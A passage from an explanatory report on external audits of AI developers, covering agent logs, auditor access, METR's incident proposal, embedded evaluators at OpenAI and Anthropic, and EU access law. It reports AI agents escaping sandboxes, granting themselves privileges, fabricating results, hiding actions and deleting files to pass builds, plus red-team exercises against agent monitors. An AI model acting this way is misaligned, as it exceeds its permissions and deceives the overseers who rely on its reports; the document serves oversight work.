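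Readers also overestimated how strong their evidence was. Dai and colleagues asked three models to label which of their citations rested on more than the agent's own words. All three claimed such support for a larger share of their citations than a mechanical check found, by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. This is a reason to have software label who wrote each entry, as the table of minimum documentation proposes, rather than leave readers to infer it.

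Giving the reader an independent record didn't help much by itself. In the main set of runs, adding the ledger kept outside the harness changed how often the models named the fault by two percentage points or less. Software had found nearly all the alterations by comparing the same ledger with the agent's record entry by entry. A second record therefore seems most useful if its format allows automatic comparison.

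### Which proposals researchers have tested

These experiments tested how people and models read records, but they didn't test the cards or the proposed lists of fields. Nian and colleagues haven't done a complete audit with their five dimensions, and their evidence comes from tools they built themselves. Staufer and colleagues refined their template through interviews with ten experts. The interviews and the 20 scored reports help show what information is missing, but not whether an audit card would help readers reach better conclusions.

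The best indirect support comes from the earlier experiments in which added structure or the correct answer helped models find errors. Those additions resemble some of the proposed fields. The researchers who made them had no reason to hide a fault, but some of the developers filling in these cards would.

Zhao and colleagues haven't tested their method either, but they describe a test. Researchers would start with complete records that contain known violations. They would then delete fields, entries or the whole independent record, and re-sign the shortened log so that it looked intact. Auditors would judge the claims from what was left, and the researchers would count correct verdicts and false accusations and measure how long each check took.

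## Access arrangements for outside auditors

Documentation covers the questions its writer anticipated. An auditor who reads a log usually has others, and answering them requires access to more records, to the people who ran the system, or to the system itself. With that access, the auditor can find out whether a model repeats a behaviour, what the engineers knew but did not write down, and what the developer left out of the records it handed over.

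### What each kind of access adds

Even if a developer documents its selection rule perfectly, the auditor still gets only the selected transcripts. An auditor who can search the whole store can also examine the others, and can adjust the search based on the first results. METR has negotiated this kind of access for its next assessment at OpenAI, which covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. According to the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR can sample the run's checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records, and sets its own priorities. The access is limited to that run, so METR's findings won't cover OpenAI's other runs.

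Interviews can give auditors information that staff never wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". For example, an employee might mention a second message board that the auditor didn't know to ask about.

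Access to the model helps auditors work out why it took an action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that catching a bad action isn't enough to conclude that a model is misaligned, because it may have acted for benign reasons. The post adds that when researchers have looked into worrying behaviour, they have largely found benign explanations. Auditors can ask the model why it acted, but rerunning the task with one thing changed is a better method, given how the models in UK AISI's tests described their own cheating.

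Suppose the agent deleted the archive after the instruction "make the build pass". The log of that run, however well annotated, can't show whether the agent would have obeyed an explicit ban on deletions. An auditor with the model, the scaffold and a copy of the server could test this by running the task 20 times with the original instruction and 20 times with an added line that forbids deletions under /srv. If the agent deletes the archive in 15 of the first 20 runs and in none of the others, the vague instruction is a more likely explanation than a disregard for orders. (None in 20 is still compatible with a deletion rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence.)

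The auditor also needs access to the version of the system that is released. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release but couldn't verify how well the final configuration of its safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). An auditor with accurate logs from an earlier configuration may still learn little about the system the public received.

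Training data can show where a behaviour came from. If an agent deletes files to make a build pass, an auditor could search its training attempts for similar deletions and check whether the reward function gave them high scores. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* notes that training may also suppress evidence of worse misalignment, which gives auditors another reason to examine this data. If a developer trains a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, the training may have removed the behaviour or only taught the model when to avoid it, and the test logs could look equally clean either way.

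Working on the developer's premises makes some of this access easier to grant, because the records don't have to leave the building. It also lets an auditor ask about a puzzling entry while reading it. But the access usually ends when the visit does, as Wijk and colleagues found when they wrote up the Hugging Face investigation away from OpenAI's offices.

A statement about redactions tells an audit's readers, who have less access than the auditor, whether what the developer removed mattered. In the statement on its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR reports no redactions that were important to its conclusions beyond those noted in the text. A later METR investigation estimated that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic. In the statement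 on that investigation, METR discloses that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions covered the analysis of the bottlenecks. Outsiders can therefore read the conclusion but can't check a large part of the argument for it, and they know this only because of the statement.

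### METR's proposal for investigating incidents

On July 28, 2026, a day before its staff first went to OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack, METR published a proposal for such investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the most serious ones.

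The proposal has two groups of questions. The first is about what happened: which models took part, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone or colluded, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The second is about causes, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

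METR lists the access that researchers would need to answer these questions:

- running all the models involved and trying to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident
- interviews with staff
- running classifiers over the training data, for example to count similar incidents during training.

For a deeper investigation, METR would add ablations, in which researchers remove part of the training data, train again and see whether the behaviour changes. This is the most direct way to test whether something in training caused the behaviour, and probably the most expensive, since every comparison needs another training run.

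At OpenAI, the team couldn't run the main model or study the earlier incidents in training, so it had much better access for finding out what happened than why it happened. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish basic facts sooner. The August investigation was closer to one of these than to the full investigation METR proposes.

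### What four companies showed METR

METR had already tried broader access, though no incident had prompted it. For the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and see their raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast they were progressing.

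This access showed what agents had been doing inside the companies, which tests of public models could not have shown. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. Some escaped sandboxes or gave themselves extra privileges, and others fabricated results or hid what they had done. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates the incidents on two scales, one for how far an agent knowingly exceeded its limits and one for the steps it took to avoid detection. A list of commands would rarely be enough to judge whether an agent knew it was exceeding its limits, which is one reason access to its reasoning matters.

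METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment" (a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but not to make it highly robust. The 44 incidents support the claim that such behaviour occurs, but readers can't use them to estimate how often, because they don't know how many agent runs the companies had or how many incidents the companies missed.

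The report also draws on a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee initiated. A METR researcher worked inside the company and tried to get past its systems for monitoring agents. METR's *Updates* reports that the exercise lasted three weeks and revealed several new vulnerabilities. In October 2026, METR described a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with a Redwood Research employee, which also revealed new vulnerabilities.

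A monitor's log lists only what the monitor caught, so an empty log may mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed what they did. Annotating the log can't resolve this. To find out what the monitor misses, someone has to try forbidden actions and check which ones appear in the log. The results apply only to the kinds of action the tester thought of.

The participating companies had no right to approve the public version of METR's Frontier Risk Report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR acknowledges, however, that they could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and that until they approved the inclusion of such information, they could leave the project without anyone announcing it. Unannounced withdrawal is the more serious weakness. If a company could have withdrawn after seeing an unfavourable private report, readers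 can't assume that the report lists every company METR examined. As in Dye's model of disclosure, a company that METR doesn't mention may have had something to hide or may never have taken part.

### Levels of access and assurance

Earlier debate about auditors' access focused more on the model than on its records. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguished black-box access, where auditors can only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access to the model's weights and internal computations. They also described "outside-the-box" access to information such as the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Most of the context an auditor needs to read a log falls into this last category, and better access to the weights wouldn't provide it.

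*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) focuses on the whole company rather than the model. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, is a former head of policy research at OpenAI who now runs AVERI, an organization that promotes such audits. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The lowest covers audits of a system over a limited period. The highest requires continuous verification designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

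For logs, the levels differ mainly in what the auditor has to take on trust. In a short audit, the developer usually runs the searches and attests that the transcripts are unredacted. An auditor who wants to rule out deception needs records that the developer can't alter and enough time to compare them. The August investigation at OpenAI had deep access by the field's standards, but it was short and depended on OpenAI's searches, so deep access can still provide fairly low assurance.

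GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, argues for placing evaluators inside companies because many risks depend on how developers use and govern models internally. It recommends starting with how internal agents are monitored, what security controls and permissions they have, and whether models are aligned. It also calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for escalating disagreements.

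### The embedded evaluators so far

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Altman spoke of "employee-like access". By late November both companies had started embedding evaluators, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and deploys models. By mid-October Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. METR published reviews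 of two sections of Anthropic's risk report in October and November.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
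| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second, broader assessment of monitoring still awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; nothing published on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, using tools that analyse a model's internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

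The assessors can see much that outsiders normally can't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Transluce will get many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, raw chains of thought, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

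The access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Von Arx pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI's announcement mentions discussions with researchers for Apollo and Transluce. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

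The rules on interviews limit how an auditor can get and use explanations from employees. OpenAI has to approve employees before Apollo can have substantive conversations with them, although Apollo can ask to add names. If another employee approaches an assessor, the assessor has to bring in OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

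This is partly reasonable, because an engineer's recollection can be wrong and a formal statement gives readers something to hold the company to. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But an employee who thinks a log is misleading may not want to say so in a conversation that the employer has arranged or knows about. In October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, employees who know of the dismissals have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

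The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could matter even more. If the same ban had applied to the Hugging Face investigation, Wijk and colleagues could have published very little of what they found, because most of the agents ran on an internal model. The public won't see Transluce's full findings, but Transluce will give them to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone other than OpenAI's managers will see them.

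Transluce has secured two rights in return. It can request more access during the pilot, though OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and it will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain its limits, which it calls "meta-transparency". These rights make refusals visible, so a developer that withholds a record now risks its reputation.

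### Confidentiality and independence

Developers have good reasons to restrict access. Transcripts and training records can reveal how a company builds its models, and deployment logs contain users' private messages. Auditors' computers are also a target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March. They later probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information leaked, but it treated the incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

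Auditors can avoid taking copies of logs away by working in a secure room on the developer's premises. OpenAI, for example, will supply Transluce's devices, infrastructure and workspace. This arrangement could also help protect privacy, because an auditor could work from masked conversations and look at the original text on site only where the masking has made an entry impossible to interpret. However, the developer controls the auditor's computers and could in principle see what the auditor searches for.

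For some tests, cryptography can protect both the auditor and the developer. MINT describes evaluations in which Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, and a confidential biosecurity benchmark for which the secure computation took just over a minute. This works when the auditor knows in advance what to ask, which is usually not the case for someone reading a log to find out what went wrong.

Access also takes employees' time, often in the weeks when they are busiest. This was part of the reason OpenAI initially declined in August to assemble the wider set of transcripts. Staged access is a sensible compromise because the auditor can start with a small set, measure what is missing and ask for the rest. Transluce's pilot follows this pattern, with a longer assessment planned for early 2027. Staged access fails if the developer can stop after the first stage without explaining why.

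Auditors worry first about scope, because unlimited access to one training run doesn't show them whether the next run was worse. The number of readers limits even broad access. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that keeping up with the documents would take most of their time. He has a point, but auditors of any large organization work from samples, and a team of six that freely chooses its samples can learn more than a team of sixty that reads what the company selects.

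Another problem is who pays the auditors. METR and Transluce accept free computing from the developers they assess, but no payment. METR can afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments from other sources in six months, which few new evaluators could do. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors answer to a regulator such as the PCAOB. Embedded AI evaluators have no such regulator, and Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for funding, access and reporting are unsettled.

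An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on companies to invite it back. METR admits that its relationships with companies affected the Frontier Risk Report. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. Each choice is reasonable, but all of them favour the companies, and readers can't tell how much they softened the report.

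The main trade-off in voluntary access is between how much auditors can see and how freely they can publish. An outsider who tests a public model can publish everything but sees little. Embedded evaluators see far more, but they need the developer's permission for that access and, in part, for publishing what they find. Readers of an embedded audit therefore have to trust the auditor's judgement where readers of a public test could check the evidence.

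### Legal powers

A legal duty would make access less dependent on goodwill. European law has two relevant routes, one for AI models and one for large online platforms.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any further information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission, or independent experts it appoints, evaluate the model with access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026, and can fine a provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

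Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives the European Commission and national regulators access to data from very large online platforms and search engines, and requires these platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms on request. Independent researchers can also apply to a national regulator for data on systemic risks. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request. The platform can ask the regulator to amend the request if it doesn't have the data or if access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must then propose an alternative.

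| Route | Who chooses the records | Can the auditor compel an explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pilots | The assessor asks and OpenAI decides | No |
| AI Act, Article 91 | The Commission specifies them and the provider finds them | Yes, if the Commission needs it to check compliance |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission or its experts produce their own by testing the model | Mostly unnecessary for their own tests |
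| Digital Services Act, regulators | The regulator | Yes, about how algorithms work and how the platform tested them |
| Digital Services Act, researchers | The researcher proposes and the regulator approves | Only in the form of documentation |

Neither the AI Act nor the Digital Services Act gives an independent auditor a general right to read an AI developer's transcripts. The AI Act gives its powers to the Commission, and outside experts can use them only if the Commission appoints them. The Digital Services Act gives researchers their own right of access, but that right is meant for platforms and doesn't cover logs of a developer's internal tests. Even when a request is binding, the search is often done by the company, which knows where its records are. An authority therefore needs to specify how the company must search, as the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT case tried to do by insisting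 on the whole sample.

The Digital Services Act is ahead of the AI Act in its rules on researchers' access. A delegated act that took effect in October 2025 sets out the details and has platforms supply documentation, such as codebooks and changelogs, along with the data. Researchers could have learned about the users missing from Facebook's dataset from a codebook, which explains what each field means. Bagchi and colleagues could have used a changelog to date the emergency changes to the news feed.
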